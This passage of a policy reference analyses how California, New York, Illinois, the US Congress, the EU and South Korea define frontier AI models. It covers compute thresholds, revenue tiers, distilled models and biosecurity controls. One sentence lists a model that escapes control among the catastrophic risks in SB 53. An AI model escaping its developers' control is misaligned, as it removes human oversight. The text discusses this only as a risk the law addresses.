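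The remaining option is to control what goes into the models and what comes out, rather than the models themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a proposal for "Biosecurity Data Levels", under which controls on data would become stricter as its potential for misuse rose. If data is what limits these models, controlling it is sensible. It also needn't affect most of biology, since 97% of entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, come from cellular organisms and only 2% from viruses, of which a fraction are dangerous. The teams behind Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 have already chosen to leave certain viral sequences out of their training data.

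However, vaccine researchers need some of the same data, so they would have to apply for access and wait. Controls also can't do much about data that people have already copied around the world. They would work best for new experimental results, especially kinds that laboratories have not yet produced in quantity.

DNA synthesis screening happens after the design stage, when companies that make DNA to order check the customer and what they have asked for. The check works the same way whether the design came from Evo 2, a chatbot or a textbook, so nobody has to decide which models are advanced. NTI reported the first serious bipartisan bill in the US Congress to make screening compulsory, and considered this kind of policy change more consequential than the year's technical progress. Screening still has gaps, because customers can order from countries with weaker rules, some laboratories have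 benchtop machines that make DNA, and the screening software has to keep pace with better design tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore recommends combining screening with safeguards on models and oversight of benchtop machines.

Compulsory screening looks like the best first step because it doesn't depend on predicting which models will prove dangerous. Data controls and a narrow category for the riskiest biological models could follow, and they would be easier to justify as the evidence improved. None of these measures requires calling the models frontier models. A descendant of Evo 2 or Carbon-X would be a frontier model on the same grounds as the leading chatbots if it could also plan experiments, write software and discuss unrelated subjects about as well as they do. Its biological abilities would be an extra reason to test it carefully.

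## What do different definitions change in law?

A company that trains a model legally defined as frontier may have to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and pay for a yearly audit. California, New York and Illinois now use almost the same definition, and a bill in Congress would apply it nationwide. The European Union's definition is broader. Most driving, biological and medical models fall outside all of these definitions, so the choice of definition matters more for small models that are as capable as large ones, and for large models that can do only a limited range of tasks.

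### Who has duties under the American laws?

California's SB 53 divides developers into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA, every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases such a model, which includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident puts lives in immediate danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

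A developer belongs to the higher tier if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. These large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, because the model helped with a weapon, committed a serious crime without human oversight or escaped control. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of such risks from models they use internally.

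Revenue from any source counts, so a supermarket chain that trained one qualifying model would be a large frontier developer, while a research lab that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would not. If the lab never released its model, it wouldn't have to publish a release report, but it would still have to report incidents.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, initially used a different definition, which covered any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It had no test of generality, so a video generator or driving model could have qualified on training compute and cost alone. It also covered models distilled from such a model if training them cost more than $5 million. The act barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical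 harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the old definition with California's, including the generality test and the $500 million tier. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the definition no longer includes distilled models. The amendments also removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

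In some ways the amendments made the law broader. They removed the cost floor, so the law covers any foundation model that crosses the compute threshold, however little it cost to train. The law also places basic duties on frontier developers that have spent less than $100 million on training, which the original version exempted. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same definitions as California's law but adds heavier duties. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed the rules on safety plans and reports. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's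 fee can't depend on the result.

In both New York and Illinois, the fines of up to $3 million apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers also have duties, but the penalty sections set no fine for violating them. The revenue threshold that separates the two groups therefore matters nearly as much as the compute threshold.

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), repeats the states' definition of a frontier model but sorts developers into three tiers by their finances over the previous 36 months. Large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, would have to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor. For very large developers, a government-licensed organisation would also assess whether their safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its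 catastrophic risks.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says a provisional suspension order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill with Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees that day, and lists no further action as of 9 September.

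| Text | Models covered | Highest tier of developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Foundation models above 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue last year | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, original | Any AI model above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million; distilled versions above $5 million | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Signed December 2025, then replaced |
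| New York RAISE Act, amended | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Signed July 2026; safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Same as California | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | In committee as of 9 September 2026 |

New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed the disclosure statements their laws require. The first lists should show how many companies consider themselves covered, which outsiders currently can't easily tell.

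### Why did the American texts converge?

The state laws converged mostly because legislators copied California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes SB 53 as the inspiration for the laws in New York and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the shared text a template.

Copying SB 53's definition made sense because companies usually release the same model in every state, and a shared definition saves them from working out their status several times. SB 53 had also won Governor Newsom's signature, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Some members of Congress want uniformity too. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that the bill would prevent a patchwork of state regulations.

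The appearance of 10²⁶ in five texts is therefore weak evidence that it is the right number. Maldonado argues that these definitions have no strong technical basis, and notes that no model on the market had crossed the threshold when the Biden administration first used it. Copying also spread one of the definition's weaknesses when New York dropped its rule for distilled models to match California.

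### Rules in other countries

South Korea uses the same compute threshold. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 together with a more detailed decree, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says the safety duties for "high-performance AI" apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, and that operators may have to set up a risk management plan and measures to protect users. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* adds that the system must also use cutting-edge technology and be risky enough to significantly affect safety and fundamental rights. A very large but harmless model should therefore be exempt, though its developer may have to argue that it is harmless.

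In many other places a precise definition would change little, because few binding rules depend on it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions that are influential but have no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions in the study were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments didn't define general-purpose AI. Definitions appeared mainly in guidance and strategy documents. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

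Schwab and colleagues used the threshold in SB 53 to decide which places had no frontier developer. That put France and Canada in the sample, because outside estimates place the models of Mistral AI and Cohere below 10²⁶ FLOP. But *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way, lists Mistral Large 3 as one of seven frontier models. Both uses are reasonable, but under a law like California's the difference would decide whether Mistral had any duties as a frontier developer.

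### Seven models under five definitions

The table below applies five definitions to seven kinds of model. The last column shows an imagined law that covers only the most advanced large language models. The table assumes that the leading multimodal model, which handles images or sound as well as text, is very good at hacking and that the distilled model has kept this skill. "Yes" and "No" are fairly firm. The other answers depend on facts that companies or governments haven't published, or on wording that no court has interpreted.

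| Model | Bare 10²⁶ line | SB 53 | EU systemic-risk class | Executive order 14409 | Language models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading multimodal model | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Small distilled model of similar ability | No | Probably not | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Driving model | Probably not | No | No | No | No |
| DNA model | No | No | No | No | No |
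| Speech-transcription model, 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mammography classifier | No | No | No | No | No |
| Imagined video model, just over 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Uncertain | Probably | No | No |

Nearly everyone would call the leading multimodal model a frontier model, but Anthropic's statement about the model's training compute suggests that the American threshold may not cover it. If a company has an older model above the threshold and a newer, better one below it, the older model makes the company a frontier developer, but SB 53 requires a safety plan only for its frontier models. The company wouldn't have to report an incident involving the newer model, although California and Illinois encourage it to.

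A law for language models only would probably cover the leading model, though its developer could dispute the label.

Definitions based on ability treat the small distilled model differently from those based on training. Ability counts under both the executive order and the EU's class, so both would probably include the model. Under SB 53, its status depends on how the developer made it. If the developer trained it from scratch on the large model's outputs, the large model's compute probably wouldn't count. If the developer instead removed parts of the large model and retrained the rest, California could argue that the result is a modified version of the large model, and that the large model's compute therefore counts too.

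New York's original law handled this case better. Its threshold for distilled models was $5 million, which buys about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the rental price and chip speed used earlier in this reference. That is a twentieth of the main threshold, so it would have covered a fairly modest training run.

The imagined video model clearly passes the compute test but may have a limited range of abilities. Like an image generator, it could pass or fail SB 53's generality test, depending on how a court reads "generality of output". In the EU, the Commission's working rule suggests that it is general-purpose, and it would then be presumed to pose systemic risk because of its compute. The executive order doesn't cover it because it can't break into computers.

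Leaving a model out of the legal definition seems right if it only makes videos, since none of the catastrophic risks listed in SB 53 fits such a model well. If its developer started using it to control robots, the case for covering it would be much stronger, even though its training compute would be the same.

### What each mistake costs

When a law covers a harmless model, the developer spends time and money complying. Maldonado calls this a "compliance tax" and adds that a category with too many models is less useful for singling out exceptional ones. According to Sexton, Epoch AI's projections imply that 239 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. The number of companies should grow more slowly, since one company can train many models. Each company needs only one safety plan, but it has to publish a report for every new frontier model, and officials may have to search hundreds of reports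 for the few that matter.

The burden of being covered by a definition depends on the duties that come with it. Under SB 53, a small company with a video model could put the required facts in the documentation it already publishes. A large company in Illinois would also have to pay for an audit every year. Under the federal bill, a violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

Failing to cover a dangerous model can do far more harm. Its developer would have no duty under these laws to plan for catastrophic risks or report incidents, and the law's special protection for employees who raise concerns might not apply. The federal bill's emergency power would not apply to a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP unless it was a modified version of one already under an order.

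The two mistakes also differ in how easily lawmakers will notice them. Companies complain about duties they consider pointless, but nobody has to report on a model the law doesn't cover, so a gap may stay hidden until something goes wrong. This is a reason to cover a wide group of models if the duties are light.

Legal duties can grow while the definition stays the same. Illinois took a definition that California had written for a transparency law and added a requirement for yearly audits. New York's law lets the state office that administers it consider extra reporting requirements. A company that accepts a broad definition in return for light duties has no guarantee that those duties will stay light, so legislators should reconsider who is covered whenever they add a serious burden.

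### Four ways to draw the line better

A legislature could keep one definition that mentions no architecture, but let models qualify by ability as well as compute. This would solve the problem of distilled models and would still work if something other than a language model became the most capable kind of AI. However, companies would find it harder to know before training whether the law applied. The definition would also still miss dangerous narrow models unless the legislature dropped the generality test, and then it would have to explain why a hospital's classifier or a car's driving software wasn't covered.

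Another option is to set separate thresholds by field, as President Biden's 2023 order did for biology. Regulators could then choose a number and a set of duties that suited each kind of model. But the boundaries between fields are easy to exploit. Take a DNA model with 40 billion parameters and 9 trillion training tokens, about the size of Evo 2. If a special threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, the developer could add 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text:

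6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DNA would then make up 47% of the training tokens. At the prices used earlier, the extra training would cost about $2.4 million, which a well-funded company might pay to avoid the rules. The regulator could respond by counting the amount of biological data instead of its share, but every threshold would have to be designed with similar care.

Regulators could also apply the rules to developers instead of models, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. This approach suits risks that come from how a company behaves, such as poor protection of model weights or careless use of an unreleased model. A company that spent billions on AI would have duties for all its work, including its small distilled models, and couldn't avoid them by training a model just below a compute threshold. Auditors also have long experience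 checking what companies spend.

The federal bill partly follows this approach, since its higher tiers depend on AI spending as well as revenue. A company with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would be a large developer under the bill but not under California's law. It would still have duties under the bill only if it had started training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A lab that spent $8 billion on AI over three years but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier, because the higher tiers require both revenue and spending. Removing the revenue condition would close that gap.

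Even a test based only on spending would miss a small group that found a much cheaper method or modified a powerful model it had downloaded. It would also cover companies that spend heavily on driving software or advertising systems. Excluding that work would reopen the argument about what kind of model counts. Rules for developers therefore seem more useful alongside a definition of frontier models than in place of one.

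The remaining option is to regulate how AI is used. The law could ban fraud, control police use of face recognition and make hospitals check their software, whether or not the models involved were at the frontier. Sexton points to the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images without consent and doesn't restrict the underlying tools. Governments already favour this approach. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions in their sample targeted what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

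Rules on use work well when a regulator can find the user and the harm is modest in scale. They are weaker against a model that could help many strangers make weapons. Schwab and colleagues warn that enforcement then has to wait for harm. Use rules would also be hard to apply to theft of the weights, which can happen before anyone has used the model.

I think it would be best to combine these approaches. An architecture-neutral definition can cover testing and incident reports, while rules for developers cover security and internal use. Driving, medical and most biological models need rules specific to their fields. This would require more laws, but each would have a simpler purpose.

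### How can a definition change?

In California, New York and Illinois, the legislature has to pass another law to change the compute threshold. The yearly recommendations from California's Department of Technology don't take effect on their own, and neither will any updates that the responsible offices in New York and Illinois recommend in their annual reports, which start in 2028 and 2029 respectively.

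SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to keep the definition focused on models at the frontier of AI development. It also calls for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training begins if possible. These aims conflict if the best models no longer use the most compute. Letting models also qualify through test results would follow the frontier more closely but make the definition less simple.

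The states' definitions could also diverge. Each law sets its threshold separately, so if California lowered its threshold to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the others would stay at 10²⁶. SB 53 partly addresses conflicting definitions by directing the department to align with a federal definition where this fits the law's purposes.

Agencies can usually act faster than legislatures. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that agencies often also have more technical expertise, while statutes have greater democratic legitimacy and are harder to challenge in court. An agency generally can't override a definition in a statute. Courts no longer defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and under the "major questions doctrine" they look for clear permission from Congress when an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. A legislature that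 wants an agency to update a definition should therefore say so explicitly.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government raise its thresholds but not lower them. Officials would review them at least every two years, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. Yet more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If leading models are already near or below 10²⁶ FLOP, the change most likely to matter is a lower threshold, which the bill would not allow.

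The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Any gap in the federal definition would then apply nationwide, and California couldn't fill it. A small change to the text, letting officials raise or lower the threshold, would remove much of this problem. The European Commission already has a more flexible power to amend the AI Act's compute threshold.

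The fastest method is designation, in which an official names a particular model. The AI Act and executive order 14409 both allow this, and it can cover a surprising new model within weeks. But companies find designation harder to plan for, and an official might treat a political ally more gently than a rival. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce both problems.

In an August 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado proposed that the U.S. Congress direct a government body to define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. That body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, would consult the private sector and update the definition regularly. In May, Sexton had similarly proposed that the federal government designate frontier models based on their capabilities, in coordination with CAISI.

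These proposals deal with the main weakness of the present American definition, but they leave three concerns. CAISI's deeper work with developers is voluntary, so it might not get full access to the models it most needs to test. The companies it consults would also have an incentive to favor criteria that their own models don't meet. And Maldonado wants the category to stay small, but a definition based on ability could enlarge it by including cheap distilled models. Congress could address the first two concerns by requiring access and including independent researchers in the consultation. It could limit the third by letting CAISI remove harmless models above the compute threshold as well as add dangerous ones below it.
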